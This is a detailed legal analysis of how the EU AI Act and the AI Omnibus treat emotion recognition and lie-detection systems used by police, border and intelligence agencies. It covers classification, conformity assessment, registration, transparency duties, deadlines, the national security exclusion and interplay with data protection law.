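Points 1, 6 and 7 of Annex III apply to these systems only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law". The European Commission takes this to mean that a system can be listed in the annex and still be illegal to use. Recital 63 supports this reading because it says any use must comply with the Charter of Fundamental Rights and other EU and national law.

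Annex III therefore sets conditions for a use but does not authorise an agency to carry it out. Even if a vendor documented its interview tool perfectly and the tool passed its conformity assessment, a border force would still need a separate legal basis for recording travellers and analysing their voices, and its use of the tool would have to comply with asylum rules. Without that legal basis, the use would be unlawful.

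The Commission repeats the warning in its introductions to both the law enforcement and the migration entries. The warning matters politically as well as legally, because an agency that wants to buy a lie detector may cite its listing in Annex III as approval. But an agency can't tell from the warning which of the draft's examples would be lawful. The Commission calls the border interview tool high-risk without saying whether any member state's law currently permits it. Readers could easily take a worked example of guards using the tool as a sign that this is lawful.

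### The provider's stated purpose

Most of these classifications depend on the provider's stated purpose for its product, and the provider makes the first assessment itself. Relying on the stated purpose is useful because the provider has to classify the system before selling it, when nobody yet knows how customers will use it, and because regulators can check the provider's written materials.

Providers may describe a lie detector as something else, and the European Commission has tried to prevent this. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. A system sold as suitable for almost everything is also high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. If a company sold its tone-marking software to police with the slogan "know which answers to question", a regulator would have good grounds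 to call it a lie detector.

A system's intended purpose can also change after it is sold. Under Article 25, anyone who changes that purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A border force that bought ordinary transcription software and officially adopted its tone markings as a credibility test would become the provider of a high-risk system. The same would apply if it set up a general-purpose AI model to judge travellers' honesty from video.

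The Act's treatment is much less clear if individual officers start treating the markings as signs of lying, since the manual has not changed and the agency may not know. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and foreseeable misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk. To detect the problem, regulators would need to see how officers conduct interviews, which the provider's documents would not show.

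The polygraph entries, points 6(b) and 7(a), cover only public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, such as a security firm hired by a border force. The European Commission says that a company does not act on an authority's behalf merely by complying with a legal obligation, and gives the example of an accounting firm that looks for money laundering. By the same logic, the entries would not cover an airline that used voice stress analysis on passengers to avoid penalties for carrying people without valid papers.

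This gap may also include some customs work. The Commission excludes customs officers' administrative work, such as collecting duties, from the law enforcement entries, and point 7(a) concerns migration, asylum and border control. A lie detector that customs officers used only to check whether travellers owed duty on their purchases might therefore fall under neither polygraph entry.

In both cases, the lie detector could be high-risk only under point 1(c), which applies only if the tool also counts as emotion recognition. If courts accept that detecting deception from biometric data means inferring an intention, the airline's and the customs officers' tools would be high-risk as well. If courts instead follow the draft in separating deception from emotion, the same software could be high-risk when a border guard uses it but exempt from the high-risk rules when an airline does.

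## What duties apply to police and border agencies, and from when?

Under the AI Act, police and border agencies that use emotion recognition on the public currently have one main duty, which is to tell people that the system is running unless they are using it to fight crime. Most of the other duties start on 2 December 2027, but for systems on the market before that date, agencies generally have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Even then, several rules will be less strict for security agencies than for companies.

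### The ordinary duties

The provider must meet the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15. It must identify the risks its system poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat this throughout the system's life. One risk of a border lie detector is that it flags nervous people who are telling the truth.

The provider must also use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. A regulator can check whether the data are representative, for instance by asking how many of the faces are of people from the countries most asylum seekers come from. Checking the data for errors is much harder, because most emotion labels record only what annotators perceived.

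Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum. A vendor could state an accuracy of 75% in its instructions and argue that this is appropriate for a tool that only supports an officer. A regulator could reply that nearly everyone the tool flags at an ordinary border crossing would be truthful.

High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the agency must keep these logs for at least six months. A lawyer challenging a refusal of entry could then ask what score the system gave and when. The agency must also assign trained people to oversee the system and give them the authority to ignore its output or switch it off. A single guard may act on an emotion score, because the two-person check in Article 14(5) applies only to remote biometric identification.

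Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The assessment must describe how long and how often the body will use the system, who will be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. The body must send the results to the market surveillance authority but doesn't need its approval. The AI Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) lets agencies reuse parts of their data protection impact assessment. This saves work, but an agency that mostly copies a document about data security may give little thought to whether the system can distinguish fear from guilt.

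Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A traveller refused entry after a poor credibility score would have a good claim. The agency might answer that it based the refusal on the traveller's documents, not the score, and an outsider would find that hard to disprove without the logs. EU or national law can also restrict the right, and people who never learn that a system assessed them will not know to ask for an explanation.

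### Who checks the product before use

Lie detectors get a weaker check than emotion recognition systems. These are the routes under Article 43:

| Annex III entry | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Point 1(c), emotion recognition for a private user such as a stadium | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise an outside "notified body" |
| Point 1(c), emotion recognition for police, immigration or asylum authorities | The provider, on the same condition; otherwise the market surveillance authority |
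| Points 6(b) and 7(a), polygraphs and similar tools | The provider alone |

Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. If no such standards exist and the Commission has not adopted common specifications instead, the provider of a system listed in point 1 of Annex III cannot assess the system's compliance itself.

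According to the text of Article 43 on the European Commission's website, a company selling to the police must use the market surveillance authority as its notified body, whereas a company selling to a stadium may choose any notified body designated for this kind of system. A public authority does not compete for vendors' business and may find it easier to handle secret material. But the same authority later has to enforce the rules against the product, so if the system turns out to be unreliable, the authority would have to admit that its own assessment was wrong.

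The requirement for an outside check may also not last long. It applies mainly because standards are missing, and legislators delayed the high-risk rules partly to give the standards bodies time to finish them. If the standards are ready when the rules start to apply in December 2027, vendors of police emotion recognition will be able to assess their own systems from that date.

Lie detectors are not subject to an outside check in the first place. The AI Omnibus added a list of the kinds of AI that notified bodies can apply to assess, and the list has a code for emotion recognition but none for polygraphs.

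### What a self-assessment can look like

In January 2026, Autischer and colleagues published the results of a full trial run on the RIOT art installation. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire and covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers assessed only reliability and fairness, and did not have time to assess other areas that also carried medium risk.

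The rebuilt system passed in both areas. Its accuracy of 68% was above the minimum of 60%, but it misread about one face in three. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white people, 67% for Asian people and 62% for African-American people. The researchers considered the largest gap, 7.85 percentage points, acceptable. They had used software to estimate the race, age and gender of the people in the pictures, so errors in those estimates could have affected the comparison.

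Some of the results were acceptable only for an art installation. Accuracy on blurred images fell to about 55%, below the 60% minimum, but the researchers reasoned that the installation's operators could keep its camera in focus, which an officer running with a body camera can't do. To test whether headscarves and caps confused the system, the researchers covered parts of the faces with simple shapes, and accuracy stayed above 66%. A border force would want results for people actually wearing headscarves.

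The exercise improved the system. Only technical testing revealed the original model's low confidence, which was not apparent from the documented accuracy figure. This is a good argument for requiring vendors to test their products as well as complete the paperwork.

Autischer and colleagues say that passing did not amount to legal compliance. The harmonised standards were unfinished, the catalogue is not one of them, and a provider also needs a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. Their trial still suggests how a lie detector vendor might assess itself. The people who built the system also judged which gaps were acceptable and which weaknesses did not matter, and a vendor with a commercial stake could easily judge itself more leniently than these researchers did.

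### The register the public cannot read

Providers must enter high-risk systems in an EU database before selling them, and public authorities must register their use. Most entries will be public, but under Article 49(4), those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and the responsible national authorities can access, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* page.

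The secure entries also contain less information. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks what the Act leaves out for these agencies:

- The provider does not have to describe the system's input data and operating logic, or file its certificate, declaration of conformity or instructions for use.
- The agency does not have to file summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments.
- Anyone testing a system in real conditions does not have to summarise the test plan.

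The remaining information is mostly the names of the provider and the agency, the product's name and purpose, whether it is still in use, and the countries where it is available. A market surveillance authority could therefore learn more from the public entry for a supermarket's emotion recognition camera than from the secret entry for a border guard's. The authority can demand the missing documents, but it must know to ask for them.

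The registration rules also leave a gap for systems that a vendor considers exempt under Article 6(3). Vendors normally must register which of the four conditions for exemption they rely on, but vendors of police and border systems only have to register that the system exists and what it is for.

Some secrecy is justified, because a smuggler who knew which facial movements a system detected could practise avoiding them. A border force therefore has reason to hide the operating logic from the public, but not to hide it from the regulator or to conceal that it uses emotion recognition. Statewatch complains that the EU is developing AI for security agencies "away from the public eye". Under the present rules, a journalist who wanted to know whether a successor to iBorderCtrl was in use would have to file an access request, as Breyer did.

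### Using a system before anyone has approved it

Article 46, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets a market surveillance authority temporarily authorise an agency to use a system while its conformity assessment is under way. The authorisation must be for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life.

In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities may start using the system before they request authorisation, but they must request it during or after use "without undue delay", according to the article's text on SpringLex. After a bombing, for example, a police force could use an unassessed system to search stations for agitated faces and apply for authorisation while it was running. An immigration office without police powers would have to apply before using the system.

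If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and discard all the results. But discarding the results does not help people the police may already have questioned or detained because of them. The Act also sets no fixed time limit for the request, whereas police must apply within 24 hours for urgent use of live facial recognition.

Article 46 only postpones the conformity assessment. It doesn't make a banned use lawful, and the authority may approve a system only if it concludes that the system meets the technical requirements. That could be very hard to establish in a few days for a product nobody has assessed, so a careful authority might refuse most requests, though it would be under heavy pressure to approve them after an attack.

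### Telling people that a system is running

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required deployers to inform people who are exposed to an emotion recognition system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, issued on 20 July 2026, contain the details.

The duty covers everyone exposed, including children. The deployer can use a sign, an icon or a spoken announcement, as long as it is clear and accessible and comes no later than the first exposure. For example, a border agency could put up a notice at the entrance to the passport hall. The AI Act does not require the notice to include the reason for using the system, its accuracy or the traveller's score, but data protection law may require more information.

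The duty also applies when an agency analyses recordings later, which could be difficult in practice. If a border force filmed interviews in January and decided in March to run new software on them, it would have to find the travellers and tell them, unless it had warned them in January that this might happen.

Article 50(3) covers emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, but it does not mention lie detectors. If a court decided that a lie detector such as Silent Talker was only a polygraph and did neither of these things, travellers would have no right to a notice under this rule. An animated border guard like iBorderCtrl's would still fall under Article 50(1), which requires the provider to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, but not that the machine is scoring their faces.

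Article 26(11) will close part of this gap from 2 December 2027 by requiring deployers to tell people when a high-risk system, including a lie detector, is used to make or support decisions about them. For law enforcement, the information rules in the Law Enforcement Directive apply instead, and these allow national law to delay or withhold some of the information.

### Does the crime exception cover migration control?

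The duty in Article 50(3) does not apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating criminal offences, subject to safeguards. *AI Transparency*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds prosecution to this list, but prosecution appears only in the Act's similar exceptions for chatbots and synthetic content. The Slovenian regulator AKOS correctly leaves prosecution out.

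The exception for emotion recognition is in one way easier to use than those for chatbots and deepfakes. The European Commission says that undisclosed use of a chatbot or deepfake needs an explicit law, whereas emotion recognition only needs rules on police powers that permit its use without informing people. It is unclear how different these tests are, because a rule that lets police secretly analyse someone's emotions sounds much like an explicit authorisation.

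The exception to the duty to inform probably does not cover pure migration control. The Commission looks at the purpose of each use, not at the agency. A border force can rely on the exception when it investigates a smuggling ring, but it must still inform people if it uses the same system for something other than fighting crime. Deciding whether a tourist meets the entry conditions or whether an asylum seeker needs protection is not a criminal investigation. The Commission does not mention migration when it discusses the exception, so this conclusion is an inference from its general rule.

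The wording of the Act supports the same conclusion. When the legislators wanted secrecy for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, they listed all four in Article 49(4), but Article 50(3) mentions only criminal offences.

To decide whether the exception for detecting offences applies, a court would probably ask which legal power the officer was using. If the officer was deciding on entry, the traveller should be told. The exception could apply if the officer had already begun investigating a suspected forger under criminal law. A border agency's best argument for a wider exception is that the two purposes overlap. In some member states, entering illegally or lying to an immigration officer is itself a crime, so software that looks for lies in a visa interview could be said to detect offences. But this reading would cover almost every border interview, so the duty would hardly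 ever apply to the people it was meant to inform.

Many real cases will start as general screening and turn into criminal investigations. An agency that screens everyone in a passport hall would have to put up a notice for ordinary travellers, and smugglers would see it too. The agency could avoid alerting them only by reserving its covert system for separate criminal investigations.

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and an EU body such as Frontex can be fined up to €750,000, as McCann FitzGerald notes. Member states decide how far these fines apply to their own police.

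### The dates

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Its recitals cite late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the main reasons.

| Date | What starts or ends |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education |
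| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people about emotion recognition; formally also the rules on registration, urgent use and explanations |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk classification, technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers, including the fundamental rights impact assessment |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of the EU's large databases that were in service before 2 August 2027 |

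The delay covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The registration duty is in the fifth section, so Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists it as in force since 2 August 2026. But the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the first section, so it does not apply yet. Until it does, there is arguably nothing to register, and nobody can demand an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay does not extend to the transparency duties.

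### Systems already in use

Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The AI Omnibus kept this deadline from the original Act but gave agencies 16 more months to acquire exempt systems.

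The exemption depends on when the provider first sold a type and model, according to recital 39 of the Omnibus in the Official Journal of the European Union, so it also covers identical devices that agencies buy later. If a vendor sold one aggression-detecting body camera to a police force in November 2027, it could sell thousands of identical cameras to other forces in 2029, and neither the vendor nor the forces would have to meet the high-risk rules until August 2030.

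This also discourages improvements. If the vendor found that its camera misread Black people's faces and substantially redesigned the model, it would lose the exemption and have to comply at once, whereas it could keep selling the camera if it left the fault alone. A small correction might not count as a significant change, but making it would be a legal risk.

Disputes could arise over which systems are "intended" for public authorities, though polygraphs under points 6 and 7 clearly are. A vendor that designed an emotion recognition camera for shopping centres and later sold some to the police might argue that the 2030 deadline does not apply to it, and the best evidence against that argument would be the vendor's own sales material.

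Some older systems may be impossible to make compliant. The software that RIOT originally used was no longer maintained, so Autischer and colleagues had to rebuild it before they could fix anything. A police force whose vendor has gone out of business could face the same problem in 2030 and would probably have to stop using the product.

AI components of the EU's large border and security databases have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they were in service before 2 August 2027, according to the consolidated text in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex X* lists these databases, starting with the Schengen Information System, a shared database of alerts on people and objects. They mainly hold alerts, visa files, fingerprints and travel records, so the deadline matters here only if someone adds emotion recognition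 or lie detection to them. A component added in October 2027 would fall under the general deadline instead, so it would have to comply five months before one added in July 2027.

None of these exemptions covers a prohibited system, because the bans in Article 5 apply regardless of a system's age. It is less clear whether older systems are exempt from the duty to inform people. Article 111(2) applies "this Regulation", not just its high-risk chapter, to older high-risk systems only after a significant change. Since every lawful emotion recognition system is high-risk, an agency could argue that it need not inform people about its older systems until 2030.

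That reading is probably wrong. Recital 39 says the grace period is meant to give providers of high-risk systems more time, and a wall notice takes little time to prepare. Legislators wrote a separate rule when they wanted to delay an Article 50 duty for older systems, as with the marking of AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page also gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date without exempting older emotion recognition systems. An agency that uses such a system for migration control should therefore already be telling travellers about it.

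## Which security uses fall outside the AI Act?

The AI Act, including the bans in Article 5, does not apply when a state uses a system exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)). Under the Act, an intelligence service may therefore use emotion recognition for these purposes without a conformity assessment, a register entry or a notice. The Act also has narrower exclusions for foreign authorities and research, and it mostly does not regulate exports.

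### What "exclusively" means

The current text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems to the extent that companies sell them, or anyone uses them, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In practice, this is stricter for sellers than for users. According to recital 24 of the Council of the European Union's adopted text, a vendor that also offers its product for policing must meet the Act's requirements, but an intelligence service that uses the product for national security remains exempt. The exemption also covers such use of ordinary commercial software, so a service could buy a call-centre tool that detects anger and run it on a foreign agent's calls.

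Plixavra Vogiatzoglou concludes in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that vendors that sell for both national security and other uses will have to develop at least two types of system, only one of them compliant with the Act. That seems too strong, because recital 24 allows an intelligence service to use the compliant version. A vendor needs a second version only if the service wants something the Act would not allow.

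The exclusion depends on the purpose of the work, regardless of who does it. The European Commission says the exclusion can cover a private company that an intelligence agency has hired to gather intelligence. By the same logic, an intelligence service is not exempt in everything it does. If it used emotion recognition to check its canteen staff's motivation, the workplace ban would apply because this would be ordinary personnel management. The service would have a much stronger case for exemption if it used the software to look for foreign spies among its analysts.

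The Act does not define national security, so the Commission uses a definition from the Court of Justice. Under that definition, national security means protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. The Court has held that road safety and the organisation of the justice system do not count as national security. The Commission also says that the activities of Frontex and Europol fall within the Act. It gives no reason, but an EU agency could hardly claim national security as its own purpose, because national security is the member states' responsibility.

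### One voice tool, three users

Suppose a company sells software that scores a person's voice for fear and deception. An intelligence service runs it on recordings of a suspected foreign agent. This is a national security purpose, so the AI Act does not apply.

Counter-terrorism police then use the same software while questioning a man they have arrested over a bomb plot. The interrogation fits both the Court's definition of national security, which mentions terrorism, and the Act's definition of law enforcement, which includes preventing threats to public security. But the national security exemption applies only to systems used "exclusively" for that purpose. The police want evidence for a prosecution, which is a law enforcement purpose even if the prosecution also protects the state. The software is therefore high-risk, under point 6(b) of Annex III for the deception score and point 1(c)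 for the fear score.

It is harder to tell whether the AI Act applies if the intelligence service asks the police to record a conversation in a café and nobody plans a prosecution. The police could then claim the national security exemption, because Article 2(3) applies regardless of who does the work. In Denmark the security service is part of the police, so one organisation may do both law enforcement and national security work. Whether the exemption applies would depend on the officers' orders and records, which outsiders rarely see.

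A border guard uses the software to interview travellers. Border control aims partly to keep terrorists out, but the guard is also deciding whether tourists meet the entry conditions. The use is therefore not exclusively for national security, and points 7(a) and 1(c) apply, even if the guard forwards every score to the intelligence service. But if an intelligence officer took over the desk to question one suspected agent, that interview would probably be exempt.

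### When an intelligence tool reaches the police

If the vendor built the software only for the intelligence service, which later lends it to the police, the system falls within the Act under Recital 24. This applies even if the police use it only temporarily. The recital also makes the police responsible for the system's compliance, and the European Commission adds that they must check compliance before they start using the system.

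The police would need to know what data the vendor used for training and how often the software was wrong, but the intelligence service might consider both secret. The police could also become the system's provider under Article 25, because they had given it a new purpose.

The grace period for older systems creates another problem. If the intelligence service bought the software in 2026 and lent it to the police in 2028, the police might argue that it was on the market before 2 December 2027 and so need not comply until August 2030. A sale outside the Act probably should not count, since recital 24 requires compliance once the purpose changes. But neither Article 2(3) nor the recital mentions the grace period.

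The intelligence service could also keep the software and tell the police that a suspect sounded afraid when he mentioned an address. Recital 24 addresses using the system for another purpose, but it does not say whether passing on a result counts as such use. Article 2(3) is clearer about systems that operate abroad and have never been on the EU market. It exempts them only if people in the EU use the output exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A court could reasonably apply the same test to a domestic intelligence service, because otherwise a result produced at home would get less scrutiny than one produced abroad.

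### What the Court of Justice has decided

The Court limited what states can do in the name of national security in two judgments of 6 October 2020. Both concerned traffic and location data, which reveal who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. *Privacy International* was about British rules that made telecoms companies hand such data to the intelligence agencies in bulk. *La Quadrature du Net* was about French and Belgian rules that made companies store it.

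According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications applies when a state orders telecoms companies to store data or hand it over, even for national security. The court rejected several governments' argument that the directive did not apply because the treaties leave national security to the member states. States may not order companies to store or hand over data indiscriminately as a routine precaution.

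The Court of Justice of the European Union allowed exceptions in *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020). A state can order companies to store everyone's data for a limited period if it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". A court or an independent body must be able to review the order. A state facing such a threat can also require automated analysis of all users' data, subject to the same kind of review. Collecting an individual's data in real time requires a valid reason to suspect that person of involvement in terrorism, and normally approval in advance.

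These rulings establish that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. They also distinguish national security from public security, since protecting national security can justify more serious intrusions than fighting even serious crime can. A general risk of unrest is not enough to justify those intrusions. A government that ordered phone companies to run emotion recognition on all their customers' calls would presumably have to meet at least the conditions for automated analysis, because a voice reveals more than a call record.

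The rulings give much less guidance on software that an intelligence service runs itself. Vogiatzoglou reads *La Quadrature du Net* as excluding from EU law only purely governmental activities that involve no private actors. On that reading, Article 2(3) arguably conflicts with the case law, because the article also exempts private companies. She adds that the case law is part of the EU's primary law, which overrides the AI Act.

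One weakness of this argument is that the governments in 2020 were trying to avoid a directive that already applied to the companies concerned, whereas the AI Act's legislators chose not to regulate an area. The treaties do not obviously require them to regulate everything they could. The case law is more useful for showing that other EU laws may still apply and for supporting a narrow reading of "exclusively", since the Court has long read security exceptions to EU law strictly.

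It is also unclear whether buying software counts as involving a private actor. In the 2020 cases, the state imposed duties on telecoms companies, whereas the vendor of a voice analysis tool only sells the state a product. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* notes that governments increasingly buy spyware and predictive tools from private companies, and calls the reach of EU law in this area "unclear and convoluted".

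Even the Court's distinction between kinds of threat may not help a vendor much. A threat can be serious and immediate one month and part of the general background the next, as Vogiatzoglou points out, but the vendor has to classify its product before selling it.

### The governments' reasons and the critics' replies

Recital 24 gives the official reasons for these exclusions. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and national security work has its own operational needs and is already governed by national rules. For military AI, the legislators considered international law a better framework, especially when it involves lethal force.

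The treaty is a good reason not to regulate how intelligence services work, but a weaker reason to exempt the companies that supply them, because the EU routinely sets standards for products. One argument for the exemption is that rules for a product only intelligence services buy would in effect regulate those services, and that technical files could reveal what a service is able to detect. The legislators could have addressed the secrecy concern with a measure like the non-public register they created for policing.

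Critics also worry that governments will interpret the exclusion too broadly. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded systems used exclusively for military purposes, but ECNL (2022), a civil society legal organisation, complained that it did not define "military purposes". The final Act added national security, also without defining it. Vogiatzoglou reports fears that governments will use the exclusion for border management, and cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent.

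AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) accepts that national security can justify exceptions, but argues that states must assess each case under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 2(3) contains no such test. The Act does not require a service that claims the exemption to notify anyone, so a regulator may never learn of the case.

The exclusion may matter more as defence budgets grow. In *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) describes AI as becoming central to the EU's defence plans. If more products start out in the military, more police forces may later receive tools that nobody has assessed under the Act.

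However, Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will build systems only for national security, because that may not be profitable. This is plausible for emotion recognition, which vendors can also sell to police forces, stadiums and call centres.

### Foreign authorities and international organisations

Article 2(4) exempts foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI while cooperating with the EU or its member states on law enforcement or justice. Without this exemption, the Act could apply to them whenever someone in the EU used their results. The exemption could cover, for example, British police who analyse a suspect's voice and send the result to Dutch police investigating the same gang.

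The exemption requires the foreign country or organisation to provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. The European Commission says the market surveillance authorities responsible for law enforcement must assess whether the safeguards are adequate. A national authority may therefore have to judge an agreement that its own government negotiated. The Dutch police would also remain responsible for using the result lawfully, though they might know very little about how the British software works.

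The exemption in Article 2(4) does not mention migration. If a foreign border agency scored asylum seekers' interviews for an EU country under a migration agreement, it probably could not rely on the exemption unless the work was also part of a criminal investigation.

### Research and trials

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Border and Migration Control* (Rinaldi and Teo, 2025) found that authorities had tested emotion recognition at EU borders but not deployed it. The research rules could therefore matter more in practice than the rules for finished products.

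Article 2(6) excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. iBorderCtrl's laboratory test with packed suitcases would probably fall under Article 2(8), but similar pilots with real travellers at a border would not, even if they had research funding.

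Developers can run real-world trials of high-risk systems under Article 60 before completing a conformity assessment. They must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority for approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the trial counts as approved in countries whose law provides for tacit approval, while elsewhere the developer must wait for authorisation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, a trial can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. A nine-month pilot like iBorderCtrl's would therefore need an extension. Police and border trials are registered in the non-public part of the EU database, so the public might not hear about them.

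Participants in a trial must normally give informed consent. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* includes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would make the trial impossible. The trial and its results must then have no negative effect on the participants, and the developer must delete their data afterwards. The European Commission's *Recital 141* also limits this exception to law enforcement, so a trial in ordinary immigration interviews would need the travellers' consent.

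These safeguards are sensible, but they make it harder to test whether the technology works. To measure accuracy, police would have to search some people the software flagged and some it did not, and a search is arguably a negative effect. A border agency could search travellers who agreed to take part, but that group would probably include few smugglers.

The Act applies to real-world trials, but the high-risk requirements they would otherwise have to meet do not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, a developer could argue that it does not need to follow Article 60.

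### Selling abroad what the EU restricts at home

AlgorithmWatch objects that companies may still export systems the EU has banned. The Act defines placing a system on the market as first supplying it on the EU market, and putting it into service as supplying it for first use in the EU. A German company could therefore sell emotion recognition to a school outside the EU, but not to one in Germany. It could also sell a lie detector to a non-EU border force without meeting the high-risk requirements.

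The Act still applies if someone in the EU uses the results. It may also apply to an EU company that monitors its employees in an office outside the EU, because Article 2(1) covers deployers established in the EU and does not require the use to take place there.

The usual defence of limiting the Act to the EU is that it mainly regulates the internal market, and that other countries can make their own rules. This explains why the high-risk requirements stop at the EU's borders, since a foreign regulator may want different tests or paperwork. The defence is less convincing for the bans, because legislators say in recital 28 that the prohibited practices contradict respect for human dignity, and a pupil's dignity does not depend on the country where they go to school.

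Export controls could close part of the gap. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, can require a licence to export surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression. But its rules on cyber-surveillance focus on tools that covertly take data from phones, computers and networks, so they may not cover a camera that openly analyses faces at a checkpoint.

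## What do data protection, asylum and human rights law add?

A police or border agency can break the law by using an emotion recognition system that the AI Act allows. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, under Article 2(7), the Act "shall not affect" EU data protection law. Asylum law and human rights treaties also still apply. But these laws hardly mention emotions, and *The regulation of emotion recognition systems in the EU* (Kolman, 2025) found no ruling on emotion recognition from the Court of Justice or the European Court of Human Rights. Most of these laws' effect on the technology therefore has to be inferred from cases about other subjects.

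### Which law applies to whom

Which data protection law applies depends on who processes the data and why. An immigration office that decides on visas or asylum must follow the GDPR, while police who investigate crimes follow the Law Enforcement Directive. EU bodies such as Frontex follow Regulation 2018/1725, which mostly mirrors the GDPR but has a separate chapter for data that agencies process to fight crime.

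| | GDPR | Law Enforcement Directive | Regulation 2018/1725 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | Immigration or asylum office | Police | Frontex, outside criminal matters |
| Usual legal basis | A public task laid down in law | A law enforcement task laid down in law | A public task laid down in EU law |
| Sensitive data | Prohibited, with listed exceptions (Article 9) | Only if strictly necessary, with further conditions (Article 10) | Prohibited, with listed exceptions (Article 10) |
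| Fully automated decisions | Article 22 | Article 11 | Article 24 |

The data protection law that applies to a border guard's work can change during a shift. The GDPR applies while the guard checks whether a tourist meets the entry conditions, but the Law Enforcement Directive applies if the guard starts a criminal investigation into a forged passport.

The European Convention on Human Rights applies to an intelligence service's own national security work, which none of the three laws covers. It is therefore one of the few European limits on uses that the AI Act excludes.

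### Why an emotion score can miss special protection

An emotion score is almost always personal data. Kolman argues that deleting or anonymising the images does not avoid data protection law, because extracting an expression from a face already counts as processing. The Court of Justice has held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, so opinions about a person count even if they are wrong. A traveller whom the software wrongly labels as afraid has rights over that label.

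The stronger rules for sensitive data are much harder to trigger because, unlike the AI Act, the data protection laws give biometric data special protection only when someone uses it to identify a person. Software that labels a stranger's face "angry" does not identify the stranger. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Hungarian data protection authority treated the results as ordinary personal data in a case about a bank that analysed voices for emotion.

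Kolman describes three ways in which emotion recognition could still involve sensitive data:

- **The system also identifies the person.** iBorderCtrl, for example, checked travellers' faces against their passports. Kolman thinks that confirming a claimed identity is not enough, but the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on facial recognition treat it as sensitive too. Even then, the special protection clearly covers the face match but not necessarily the emotion score.
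- **The data reveals something about health.** Kolman puts physiological data, such as heart signals, in this group. A single "sad" label probably doesn't belong there, but a file that records someone as sad every week might.
- **The data reveals another protected trait**, such as ethnic origin, religion or political opinions. Monitoring people's emotions at a political rally could do this.

Kolman adds that the user must be trying to deduce the protected trait. This requirement is probably too strict, because the Court of Justice said in a 2023 case involving Meta that the prohibition applies regardless of the user's aim. But the data must still reveal such a trait, and a label such as "nervous" usually doesn't.

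A fingerprint therefore gets more protection than a claim about what someone feels. There is a fair reason for this if a camera's results are not kept, because a feeling passes, whereas a fingerprint can link a person to records for life. That reason does not apply if an agency keeps the results on file.

### Legal basis and strict necessity

Public authorities need a legal basis to process even ordinary personal data. For police and migration authorities, the processing must usually be necessary for a task laid down in law. Kolman doubts that emotion recognition could be necessary and proportionate, given the disputed science and the intrusion. An agency that argued a tool was useful despite limited accuracy would need evidence of its usefulness, which the trials of SPOT and iBorderCtrl did not provide.

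The iBorderCtrl pilots relied on travellers' consent, but an agency that wanted to use a similar tool routinely could not simply do the same. Recital 43 of the GDPR warns that people can rarely consent freely when there is a clear imbalance of power, especially with a public authority. The Directive does not list consent as a legal basis.

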